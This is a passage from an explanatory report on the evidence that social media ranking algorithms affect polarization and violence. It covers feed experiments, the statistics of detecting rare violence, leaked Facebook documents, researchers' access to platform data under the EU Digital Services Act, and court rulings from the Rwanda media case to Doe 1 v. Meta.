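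The researchers measured affective polarization, or hostility toward the other party, with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group. People who saw 23 percent more became 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The margins of error only just exclude zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two groups moved in opposite directions. This is the most direct evidence so far that the order of a feed can change how people feel about another group. It does not show that X's own ranking made people more hostile than a newest-first feed would have.

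Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people, lasting up to six months around the 2024 US election. A control group kept their normal Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, while an extension gave the others one of five alternatives, chosen partly through a competition among researchers. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another added news from reliable sources.

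Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, and with ten outcomes, chance alone would often make at least one look significant. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. Stray and colleagues detected no effect on support for partisan violence, the outcome most relevant to mass harm.

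### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took people off a ranked feed that they had used for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested putting people onto one. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed for about seven weeks. They could test both changes because a quarter of the participants had been using the newest-first feed beforehand.

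Switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people who started on the newest-first feed, 25.2 percent of those who switched said the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither change affected hostility between the parties.

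The researchers' explanation is that a ranked feed changes which accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed participants more posts by conservative activists, and some participants began following those activists, whose posts would then appear in a newest-first feed too. Among the minority of participants who let the researchers record their feeds, those who had switched to ranking had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their newest-first feed than those who had stayed off ranking.

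However, people who had chosen the newest-first feed might be easier to influence. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality. A stronger test would switch the same people from one feed to the other and back again.

If the explanation is right, taking people off an algorithm in 2020 cannot show how the algorithm affected them in 2016. The YouTube viewing records from 2020 have the same weakness.

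### A short-video app in India and an imitation of YouTube

An experiment in India is more relevant to the accusations about Myanmar because it measured hateful posts about minorities. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) studied 8 million users of a TikTok-like app, which replaced the ranked feed with random posts for some of them. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 percent, but their use of the app fell by 35 percent.

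Users' exposure to toxic posts fell by less than their use of the app, so the random feed does not seem to have made the time they still spent there any less toxic. Users who had been most interested in toxic posts went looking for ones that the feed no longer showed them. In a survey, the most affected users also reported switching to other apps, where they may have found similar material. A company could therefore reduce the hatred users see on its own app by more than it reduces the total they see.

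For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube with real videos. They gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations and found limited effects on their policy opinions. This is evidence against rapid conversion, but we can learn little from it about someone like Caleb Cain, who watched far-right videos for years, or about extremist creators whom most participants would never encounter.

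### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to newest-first, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to newest-first, X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Newest-first to ranked, X | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions; none on hostility between parties |
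| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts, X | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternatives, three platforms | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

A newest-first feed and a feed without hostile posts are different baselines, and one may change feelings when the other does not. The re-ranking experiment on X therefore may not contradict the results from Facebook and Instagram, although an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain saw it as a direct challenge to them. The two experiments that took people off a ranked feed agree with each other, as do the two that targeted particular kinds of posts.

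The studies also measured different outcomes. Many Americans have held the same view of the two parties for decades, but their opinion of a new criminal investigation may depend on what they read that month. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect only on opinions about current events like this one. Guess and colleagues asked broader questions and might have missed such an effect. Hatred of an ethnic minority may be as firmly held as party loyalty, but a rumor about an attack planned for next week is new information. On this evidence, a feed would be more likely to change people's beliefs about current events than their long-held hatreds.

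### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia

Some researchers have randomly assigned people to leave a platform. Like an outage, this tests the effect of the whole platform rather than of its ranking. Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues (2021) ran the most relevant experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, reported in *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*. They asked some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019, around the commemoration of the genocide of the 1990s, and others to stay, and measured users' attitudes toward other ethnic groups.

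People who left Facebook reported lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed a person's surroundings were. Someone who lives entirely among members of one group may meet others mainly online, so leaving Facebook could remove their only friendly contact with other groups. In *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization?*, an article from CSMaP, the researchers' center at New York University, Ašimović said that deactivation "is not a panacea", especially where people have few chances for good contact offline.

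The result is a reason not to assume that people would be more tolerant without Facebook, but it comes from only one small experiment. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*, repeated the experiment in Cyprus and did not find the main effect, although part of the sample showed a similar pattern for people's offline contacts. The effect of leaving Facebook also depends on what users would have seen there. In Myanmar in 2017, for example, users who left for a week would have stopped seeing the military's pages.

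Deactivation has had mixed effects in the United States too. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* reports that in a much larger experiment, leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election did not change political attitudes.

### What changing one feed at a time misses

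All these experiments assigned individuals to different feeds or accounts while almost everyone around them kept posting as before. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment can affect another's outcome, and comparing individuals then misses part of the effect.

Suppose ranking raises hostility toward a minority in two ways. A person's own ranked feed adds 1 point on a 100-point scale. Living among people who all have ranked feeds adds another 5, because those people write angrier posts and make hostility seem normal. An experiment that moves 1,000 scattered people to an unranked feed would find an effect of 1 point, but moving the whole country would reduce hostility by 6.

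The bias could also be in the opposite direction, for example if angry posts led other people to speak up for the minority. Stray and colleagues expect their alternatives to work better if everyone has them, partly because creators would then have a reason to write more constructive posts.

The remedy is to randomize whole regions. Suppose researchers give half of a country's regions a new feed, and 80 percent of the people who influence each user live in the same region. Comparing the two halves would then capture all of the 1-point direct effect and 80 percent of the 5-point effect that comes through other people, or 5 of the 6 points.

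This requires many regions, because people in the same place tend to resemble each other and share the same local events:

effective sample = number of users / (1 + (users per region − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the fraction of the variation in hostility that lies between regions. With 200 regions of 50,000 users each and a ρ of only 0.01, 10 million users provide about as much information as 20,000 people chosen separately.

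Even a regional experiment would miss some of the effect on what people post, because a propagandist with a national audience has little reason to change style when only a few districts have a new feed. Researchers could instead group users by the language they mostly read and randomize the groups, but nearly all of Burmese-language Facebook would then be in one group, with no second group to compare it with.

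### Why experiments measure attitudes instead of violence

Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 commits a certain violent act each year, and that a ranking system raises the risk by 10 percent. In a country with 100 million users, the system would cause 100 additional acts a year. An experiment large enough to detect this would need the following number of people:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

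The risks in the two groups are p₁ = 0.00001 and p₂ = 0.000011. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The experiment would need about 165 million people in each group for a year.

With groups of that size, researchers would expect about 1,650 acts in one and 1,815 in the other, a difference of 165. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 59. In smaller groups, chance would easily hide the effect.

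| Increase in risk | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 165 million |
| 50% | 7.8 million |
| 100% | 2.4 million |

Even if the Indian experiment had divided its 8 million users equally, run for a year and matched every account to police records, it could have reliably detected only an increase of about 73 percent or more. All these figures assume that people act independently. Detecting an effect on mob violence would require even larger groups, because one riot involves many people.

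Researchers therefore measure attitudes, which everyone has and surveys can record. But hostile attitudes may not lead to violence, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization does.

A tiny change in average attitudes could still matter. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and only people more than four standard deviations above the average, about 1 in 32,000, become violent. If a feed made everyone more hostile by 0.027 standard deviations, the same size as the improvement in the six-month experiment, the number of violent people would rise by about 12 percent. But the feed might affect moderate people and not the most hostile, in which case violence would not rise.

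### The ethics of experimenting on feeds

Piccardi and colleagues told participants they were joining an experiment and obtained their consent, but about three quarters said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. They were therefore less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but they also could not easily tell when the extension was influencing them. Participants who received additional hostile posts reported about 5 points more anger, on a 100-point scale, while using the feed.

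That may be an acceptable risk for a week with consenting adults who see such posts anyway. It would not be acceptable to add ethnic incitement to people's feeds to find out whether they attack their neighbors, because participants cannot consent on behalf of the possible victims.

An experiment can also have effects after it ends. Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following the activists they had discovered through X's algorithm, so restoring the old feed might not undo the change. At the end, researchers could tell participants which accounts they had started following and offer to help unfollow them, though some participants would prefer to keep them.

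It is safer to test changes that should reduce harm. Stray and colleagues tested such changes, but even these slightly worsened people's reported experiences. They also acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises political questions, because someone has to decide which attitudes are better.

Companies already test feed changes on their users, so a company could introduce a safety measure in randomly chosen regions first. If it cannot reach every region at once, a random order is at least as fair as any other, and comparing regions with and without the measure could show whether it reduced violence. The researchers should agree in advance on what result would end the trial, because once the measure clearly works, continuing it leaves people in the remaining regions at greater risk.

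## What company records show and who can obtain them

Companies that run ranking systems hold much of the evidence that researchers try to reconstruct with coverage maps, browser extensions and automated accounts. They record what people see and click because they train their models on it. Researchers could use those records to answer several open questions about Myanmar and YouTube, but outsiders have mostly had only leaked slides and posts with no information about who saw them.

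### What a platform holds

The basic record is the impression log, which lists each time the software showed a user an item. An entry can include the time, the item's position and how it reached the user, such as through a page they follow, a friend's share or a recommendation. Other records can show why the software chose that item and what it would have chosen otherwise.

| Record | What it contains | What it could help to establish |
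|---|---|---|
| Impression logs | Who saw which item, when and by what route | How many people a post reached, and how many views followed a recommendation |
| Ranking scores | The predictions and weights for each available item, including those that lost out | What the same user would have seen under another formula |
| Model versions and launch dates | The formula in use in each country on each date | Whether violence changed first where the formula changed first |
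| Holdouts | Users whom the company kept off a feature for months or years | Long-term effects on what people see, share and write |
| Internal experiments | Results of random trials of one change | Short-term effects on whatever the company measured |

To connect exposure with violence, a researcher would have to combine these records with court files, interviews or lists of attacked villages.

### A test that Facebook's logs would have allowed

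Suppose Facebook had kept its records for Myanmar from 2012 to 2017 and let researchers use them. The researchers could have replayed the feeds of everyone in the country from July 1 to August 24, 2017, the 55 days before the army's main operation, and tracked posts from the 43 pages that UN investigators tied to the military. For each visit, the logs would need to contain the available posts, their scores and how far the user scrolled. The researchers would sort the same posts by time instead of by score and count how many from those pages the user would still have seen. The numbers in the table are invented.

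| How the post reached the viewer | Actual views | Views in a newest-first feed |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed the page | 50 million | 45 million |
| A friend shared it | 30 million | 15 million |
| Facebook recommended it | 20 million | 0 |
| Total | 100 million | 60 million |

If a page received 100 million views on Facebook and would have received 60 million with posts shown newest first, the amplification is 100/60 − 1, or about 67 percent. Older records would show how each follower had found the page. If 15 million of the newest-first views came from people who had followed the page because Facebook recommended it, the page would have received only 45 million views had Facebook shown posts newest first and never recommended pages. The amplification relative to that baseline is 100/45 − 1, or about 122 percent.

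A result near zero would have seriously weakened Amnesty's case against ranking, because the pages' own followers would explain almost all of their reach. A result of 122 percent would mean that more than half of the views depended on Facebook's software. Facebook could certainly have done part of this work, since its staff calculated what share of the views of Wirathu's video came through automatic suggestions.

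The replay would still not measure how ranking affects what people post and share. If Facebook had kept some randomly chosen users in Myanmar on an unranked feed, as Twitter did with 1 percent of its users, comparing what they wrote and shared with what users on the ranked feed did would capture some of that effect.

Researchers could also check whether people in villages where civilians joined the soldiers accounted for more of the extra 40 million views than people in similar villages nearby. That would be weaker evidence, because the software probably showed more of this material to people who already liked it.

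### What leaked documents show

The best-known figure from inside Facebook comes from the 2016 research on German political groups that Amnesty quoted. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reported that Monica Lee, a sociologist and Facebook researcher, found extremist content thriving in more than a third of the large groups. The research presentation attributed 64 percent of all extremist group joins to Facebook's own recommendation tools, mainly two features that suggested groups to users.

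The 64 percent figure for extremist groups probably includes everyone who joined after clicking a suggestion, even those who would have found the group anyway. It also has to be compared with the figure for other groups, such as gardening groups. If suggestions led to 64 percent of joins there too, the software was promoting groups in general. If they led to only 30 percent, it was giving extremist groups a particular advantage. Facebook declined to answer questions about how it had dealt with the problem, and a spokeswoman said that it was "not the same company today." The reply did not dispute the number, which makes it more credible, but did not explain it either.

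In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions", especially comments and reshares. The new score counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked documents in which Facebook's staff described complaints from European political parties. One Polish party estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. If that is right, ranking changed what people wrote. But this was the party's own estimate, and a party could blame the algorithm to excuse its own negative campaigning.

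Horwitz and Seetharaman also describe Sparing Sharing, a proposal to reduce the reach of posts favored by Facebook's most active accounts. Someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had more influence on the ranking than someone who reacted to 15, and the most active accounts were unusually partisan. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led a team working on news feed quality, wanted the change, but Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, worried about its effect on publishers with enthusiastic followings. Mark Zuckerberg approved it but cut its weight by 80 percent.

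This is better evidence about responsibility than about causation. Facebook had identified a problem and weakened a remedy, but the published account doesn't show how much hatred the full version would have kept out of people's feeds. The full version might have reduced the reach of the military's pages in Myanmar, because they depended on a small number of very active people, or it might have been ineffective, because the pages also had millions of ordinary followers.

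Tests of weaker ranking in countries at risk of violence would be more useful than any of these documents. In 2019 Facebook announced that it had begun to reduce the reach of everything posted in Myanmar by people who repeatedly broke its rules. It said it might do the same elsewhere if this reduced harm. To judge whether the change reduced harm, outsiders would need to know what Facebook counted as harm and which users or places it used for comparison. A fall in reported posts, for example, could mean that people posted less incitement or that fewer people saw and reported it.

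Leaks reach the public after at least two rounds of selection. An employee copies the documents that seem important, and journalists or campaigners quote the most striking ones. If a company tests 100 harmless changes and flags as harmful any result that would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, it will flag about five of them. If only those five reports leaked, they would be authentic but would mislead readers into thinking the changes caused harm.

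Amnesty International writes that internal studies going back to 2012 consistently indicated that Meta's algorithms could cause serious harm. A reader of leaked documents can't tell how many other studies reached the opposite conclusion. Employees may also have exaggerated problems to win support for their own projects. But they were writing for colleagues who could check the data, and most did not expect the public to read their work. Their documents are good evidence that the company was warned, but weaker evidence of how large the effect was.

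### Partnerships, public tools and lawsuits

Companies sometimes invite researchers in, as Meta did for experiments around the 2020 US election. Outside researchers dispute how far the main result applies to Meta's ordinary feed. A partnership can give researchers random assignment and detailed logs, but the company decides which questions and countries they can study. It may also have its own reasons for inviting academics. In 2018, a Facebook team working on polarization recommended partnerships partly to give credibility to changes that would affect public conversation.

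Public tools let researchers choose their own questions. Meta's CrowdTangle allowed journalists and academics to search public posts and see how many reactions and shares each had received. It did not show who had seen a post or how the software had scored it, so it could not have supported the replay for Myanmar. Meta closed it in August 2024. Twitter had withdrawn its free research access in 2023, as Boutopoulou notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026).

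People who sue a company in the United States can usually demand relevant internal documents, including records that no public tool provides, through a process called discovery. In court filings that became public in November 2025, lawyers for American school districts described a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed. The plaintiffs' lawyers select documents much as a whistleblower does, but the company can respond with its own.

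Discovery helps only if a case lasts long enough, and a court may dismiss it or the parties may settle first. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to a multibillion-dollar settlement of claims that it had harmed young users. A settlement can pay victims and change a product, but it means the two sides never argue over the documents at trial.

### The Gambia's request for deleted accounts

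In June 2020 The Gambia asked a US court to order Facebook to hand over material for its genocide case against Myanmar. The request relied on a law that lets American courts collect evidence for foreign and international tribunals. In 2018 Facebook had removed hundreds of pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military, but it had kept copies. The Gambia wanted the deleted posts and messages, the records of the internal investigation that led to the removals, and testimony from a company representative.

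Facebook objected that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 barred it from disclosing private communications. The Act protects copies that a service stores for backup, so the dispute depended on whether Facebook's copies of content it had already deleted were backups. In September 2021 the magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, decided they were not and ordered the company to produce them, along with records of its investigation. According to the American Society of International Law, the judge warned that withholding the content would waste a chance "to understand how disinformation begat genocide." Faruqui refused the request for testimony.

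Boasberg (2021), in *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc*, overturned the order as it applied to private pages and messages, ten weeks after it was made. He held that a copy can be a backup even after the original is gone. Otherwise, he reasoned, a company could remove the law's protection from any user by closing the account, and then give that person's messages to anyone it liked. This is a strong argument, and the protection covers dissidents as well as generals.

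By then, Facebook had agreed to produce public posts and their metadata. It had also given the UN investigators at the IIMM about 1.5 million pages of documents, so some of the evidence probably reached the International Court of Justice through the investigators' report on hate speech.

Even if the US court had granted The Gambia's entire request, the records would probably have revealed little about how Facebook ranked posts. The Gambia was trying to prove what Myanmar's officials had done, so it asked for their posts, their messages and signs of coordination. Private messages might have shown officers planning the campaign or discussing public opinion, which would help determine whether the army needed popular support. They would not have shown how many people saw a post because of Facebook's software.

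### Europe's right of access

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. One part of Article 40 covers data that is already public, and Article 40(4) covers private data, which researchers have been able to request since October 2025, when a delegated act with detailed rules took effect. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides. This is often Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán (2025), which reported being responsible for 15 of the 25 services the Act then covered.

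Regulators had received 49 applications for private data by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained access by then. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk by the data-access specialist Katrin Weller, who reported in mid-September that regulators had still not approved any requests. Therefore, almost a year after the procedure opened, there could be no studies based on the data.

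*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a refused application for data to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. They asked for data that included posts users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The Irish regulator refused in February 2026, on five of seven criteria. The team's members worked full time at universities, but they failed to prove that they were researchers because the documents they sent were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

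Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the application like a request for research funding, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff. Their experience doesn't show that the law cannot work, but few researchers have that much help, and an investigation of a current crisis can't easily wait four months for a refusal.

The Commission has enforced the right to public data more firmly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X accepted only 4.7 percent of applications in May 2024 and had three employees working on them part time. The Commission also found that X unlawfully prohibited researchers from collecting public posts with their own software. In July 2026 the Commission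 accepted X's plan to correct these failures within six months, although the board of national regulators considered it insufficient.

In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had broken the rules on researchers' access to public data. Meta denies breaking the law. The commitments that the Commission accepted from Meta in November 2026 cover the tools for reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions, not researchers' access to data.

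Researchers who gain access may still not find what they need. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test in which researchers used automated accounts to record posts during two elections, then looked for the same posts in Meta's and TikTok's official research tools. Meta's tool left out 49 percent of the Instagram posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. Within weeks, between 18 and 23 percent of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

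Anyone using such a tool to study incitement would therefore mostly find posts that moderators had considered acceptable. The tools also omitted much of the information a user's browser receives, including signs that the platform had demoted a post. Bekavac and Palmieri conclude that researchers mainly get data about how people use a platform, and little about how it works.

Regulators may obtain records of exposure sooner than academics do. In February 2026, Britain's Ofcom demanded data from Meta, TikTok and X, including the number of users who had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demand and lost (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). In December the European Commission reported that scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had received billions of impressions in the EU. A count of impressions for the military's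 posts in Myanmar would have been more useful than a count of the posts.

### Deletion, privacy and distance

Once a company deletes records, no law or judgment can recover them. Facebook kept the posts from the military's pages partly because the IIMM asked it to. Impression logs and ranking scores take up far more space than posts, and a company may have little reason to store them for years. In a future crisis, the first request to preserve evidence should name these logs and scores, along with the model versions and any experiments running in the country.

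Privacy is a serious objection to opening some records. Access to private messages could help investigators identify people who planned an attack, but could also help an army find its critics. TikTok has argued that looser safeguards for researchers could conflict with EU privacy law. The objection is much weaker for public posts, since X was selling the same access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. It is also weaker for the replay of the military's reach, which needs no private messages. Researchers could run the analysis on the company's computers and take away only the totals, and EU rules already provide for secure arrangements like this.

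Companies also influence the questions that researchers can ask. Applicants must describe private data they have never seen. Platforms publish catalogues to help them, but Weller called these highly superficial. The law doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies take advantage of this by interpreting the word as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. A table of monthly views by country would fit that interpretation but would be useless for the replay, which needs data on individual visits.

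Researchers in the countries with the worst violence have the least access. They may apply under Article 40 from outside the EU, but the Act covers only systemic risks "in the Union", as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). A study of attacks on the Rohingya would qualify only if it also helped to explain a risk in Europe. For private data, the applicant would need a position at an academic institution and strict data security, and would have to apply separately for each platform. A similar law in Myanmar would hardly help while Min Aung Hlaing is president, because his government would decide who could examine the records of its own propaganda.

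## How courts have handled causation

No court has yet weighed evidence on whether algorithmic ranking caused the killings that lawsuits blame on it. The closest equivalent to a trial of that question concerned one young woman's mental health.

| Case | Harm | Outcome | Did the court weigh evidence about ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwandan media case, UN tribunal | Genocide, 1994 | Convictions in 2003, narrowed in 2007 | No, but it weighed the effect of broadcasts |
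| *Twitter v. Taamneh*, US Supreme Court | Nightclub attack in Istanbul, 2017 | Claim rejected before trial, 2023 | No |
| Charleston suit | Church shooting, 2015 | Dismissal upheld, 2025 | No |
| Buffalo suits | Supermarket shooting, 2022 | Dismissed on appeal, 2025 | No |
| *Doe 1 v. Meta* | Violence against the Rohingya | Dismissal upheld, 2026 | No |
| *Meareg v. Meta*, Kenya | Killings in Ethiopia | Not heard by August 2026 | Not yet |
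| K.G.M.'s suit, California | One user's mental health | $6 million verdict, 2026 | Only as part of the apps' overall design |
| States' suit against Meta | Harm to young users | Settled during trial, 2026 | The trial ended after about a week |

American judges divide causation into two questions. The first, cause in fact, is whether the defendant's conduct helped produce the harm. Judges usually decide this with the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The second, proximate cause, is whether the connection is direct or foreseeable enough to justify liability. A judge can dismiss a suit without reaching either question, for example because the plaintiff filed too late.

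### Broadcasts and killings in Rwanda

Courts have come closest to tracing mass killing to a medium in a case involving the radio station RTLM. In December 2003 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted two founders of the station, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and Hassan Ngeze, editor of the extremist newspaper *Kangura*. The defendants' words had reached people who then killed with machetes and guns. The trial judges reasoned that a killing prompted by the media always has a more immediate cause, but that this does not excuse the people responsible for the message.

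The evidence about RTLM was unusually specific. Its announcers had named individual Tutsi on air, sometimes with their whereabouts, and attackers killed some of those people afterward. By Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, the probability that the broadcasts caused a randomly chosen killer to take part is only about 10 percent. The probability is much higher if a mob goes to a house soon after the radio has said who is hiding there.

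In 2007 the appeals judges narrowed the convictions by distinguishing direct and public incitement to genocide from instigation. Incitement, which The Gambia also alleged against Myanmar, does not require a killing. Instigation requires that the words contributed substantially to a crime that someone then committed, even if the crime might have happened without them. The instigation test is therefore closer to the test for a contributing cause than to the but-for test.

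The appeals judges accepted that RTLM's broadcasts after April 6, 1994, the day the president's plane was shot down, had contributed substantially to killings. They did not accept this for the station's earlier broadcasts or for *Kangura*. They reasoned that the more time passes between a message and a killing, the more likely it is that something else caused the killing. They overturned several convictions and cut Nahimana's sentence from life to 30 years.

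On this reasoning, the best evidence from Myanmar would be messages like the soldier's video of August 2017, which told civilians to bring swords. It would be much harder to prove that years of algorithmic ranking made hatred respectable. The Rwandan defendants also controlled what their outlets published, whereas Facebook's engineers wrote a formula that distributed other people's posts.

### Aid to an attack

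Plaintiffs in the United States have tried to get around that difference with the law of aiding and abetting, under which someone who helps a wrongdoer shares the liability. On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an American anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies had let ISIS recruit on their services and that their software had recommended ISIS videos to likely sympathizers.

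In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim by a victim's relatives that three social media companies had aided an ISIS attack. The relatives had to show that the companies knowingly gave substantial assistance to the attack. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", matching ISIS videos with interested users just as they matched everything else. The relatives had not alleged that the gunman used any of the three platforms. Thomas wrote that the result might be different if a company provided an ordinary service in an unusual way.

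Aiding an attack is different from causing it. A lookout aids a burglary even if the burglars turn out not to need him, but a locksmith who taught one of them the trade in good faith does not aid it, even if they could never have opened the door without that training. Likewise, a recommender could be a but-for cause of an attack that its owner did not aid. The justices also decided the case on the complaint alone, treating its factual allegations as true, so the ruling is not evidence of whether recommendations helped ISIS.

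### The Rohingya refugees' suit

In 2021 a Rohingya woman who had fled Myanmar sued Meta in California for at least $150 billion on behalf of a class of refugees, and a second woman later joined the suit. The Lemkin Institute's *US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta* quotes their claim that Facebook's role was "a substantial cause" of the genocide. They argued that Facebook was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care.

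The plaintiffs' theory covers every link from ranking to violence. They alleged that Meta arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with Facebook installed, that its software boosted provocative posts, and that the "social rewards" of likes and comments taught users to write more of them. They also argued that people in Myanmar were especially susceptible because they had little experience of judging what they read online. At a trial, the plaintiffs would have needed evidence for each step and evidence that these effects reached the people who attacked their villages.

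The court did not decide causation in the Rohingya refugees' suit against Meta. According to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. Such deadlines are a particular problem for claims about algorithms, because the evidence is often inside the company. Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's internal documents four years after the Myanmar army's 2017 campaign, so a refugee who waited for inside evidence about the feed risked missing the deadline.

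On April 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The plaintiffs argued that they were challenging Facebook's design, not its users' posts, but the judges held that matching users with posts is publishing and that the alleged harm depended on what the posts said. They distinguished an earlier suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because that filter could be dangerous without anyone else's posts. Suits over chatbots raise a different question, because the company's own software writes the words.

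In the opinion, which is available on FindLaw, the judges concluded that Facebook's algorithm made no "material contribution" to the posts. In Section 230 cases, this means that the company did not help to make the content unlawful, for instance by requiring users to write it. An algorithm that gave a call for murder ten times as many readers might contribute a great deal to the murders, but it would make no material contribution in this sense. The judges were not deciding whether ranking contributed to violence, and Section 230 would have protected Facebook even if the plaintiffs had proved from the company's own logs that it did.

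All three judges were dissatisfied with the law they applied. In a concurrence, Marsha Berzon wrote that she would have let the claims proceed if earlier rulings had not bound her, because recommending posts goes beyond the traditional work of a publisher. She relied partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described a platform's decisions about how to order posts as its own expressive choices. Under this reasoning, if the ordering is the company's own expression, it is not information that someone else provided. Another federal appeals court had already used the same reasoning to let a mother sue TikTok for recommending "Blackout Challenge" videos to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting the challenge.

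Ryan Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, added a concurrence. He agreed that courts had stretched Section 230 too far but thought this was the wrong case to correct them in, because the Facebook algorithm at issue dated from 2009 and was not tailored to individual users. Berzon disagreed, pointing out that the complaint also described recommendations based on users' interests. Nelson doubted that Facebook is a "product" and expected the product claims to fail even without Section 230.

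In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects to both concurrences, arguing that promoting some material over the rest is one of a publisher's central functions. He also notes that the judges never reviewed the ruling on the deadline, so the suit would stay dismissed even if Congress repealed Section 230. He is right about that, so this suit was an unpromising way to get evidence about ranking before a jury.

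In May 2026 the plaintiffs in *Doe 1 v. Meta* asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before a larger panel of 11 judges. Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The court's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases*, dated November 1, 2026, lists the cases it has agreed to rehear this way and does not include *Doe 1*. The list does not show whether the judges had refused the petition or had yet to decide.

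Two days later, in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), other Ninth Circuit judges cited that decision. A woman had alleged that Instagram's algorithms encouraged connections between sex traffickers and vulnerable users, and that Meta provided no adequate way to report trafficking. The judges rejected the claim about algorithms but allowed one about the reporting tools. The Rohingya plaintiffs had made a similar complaint, that users could not report posts in Burmese, but forfeited it because their lawyers hardly argued it on appeal.

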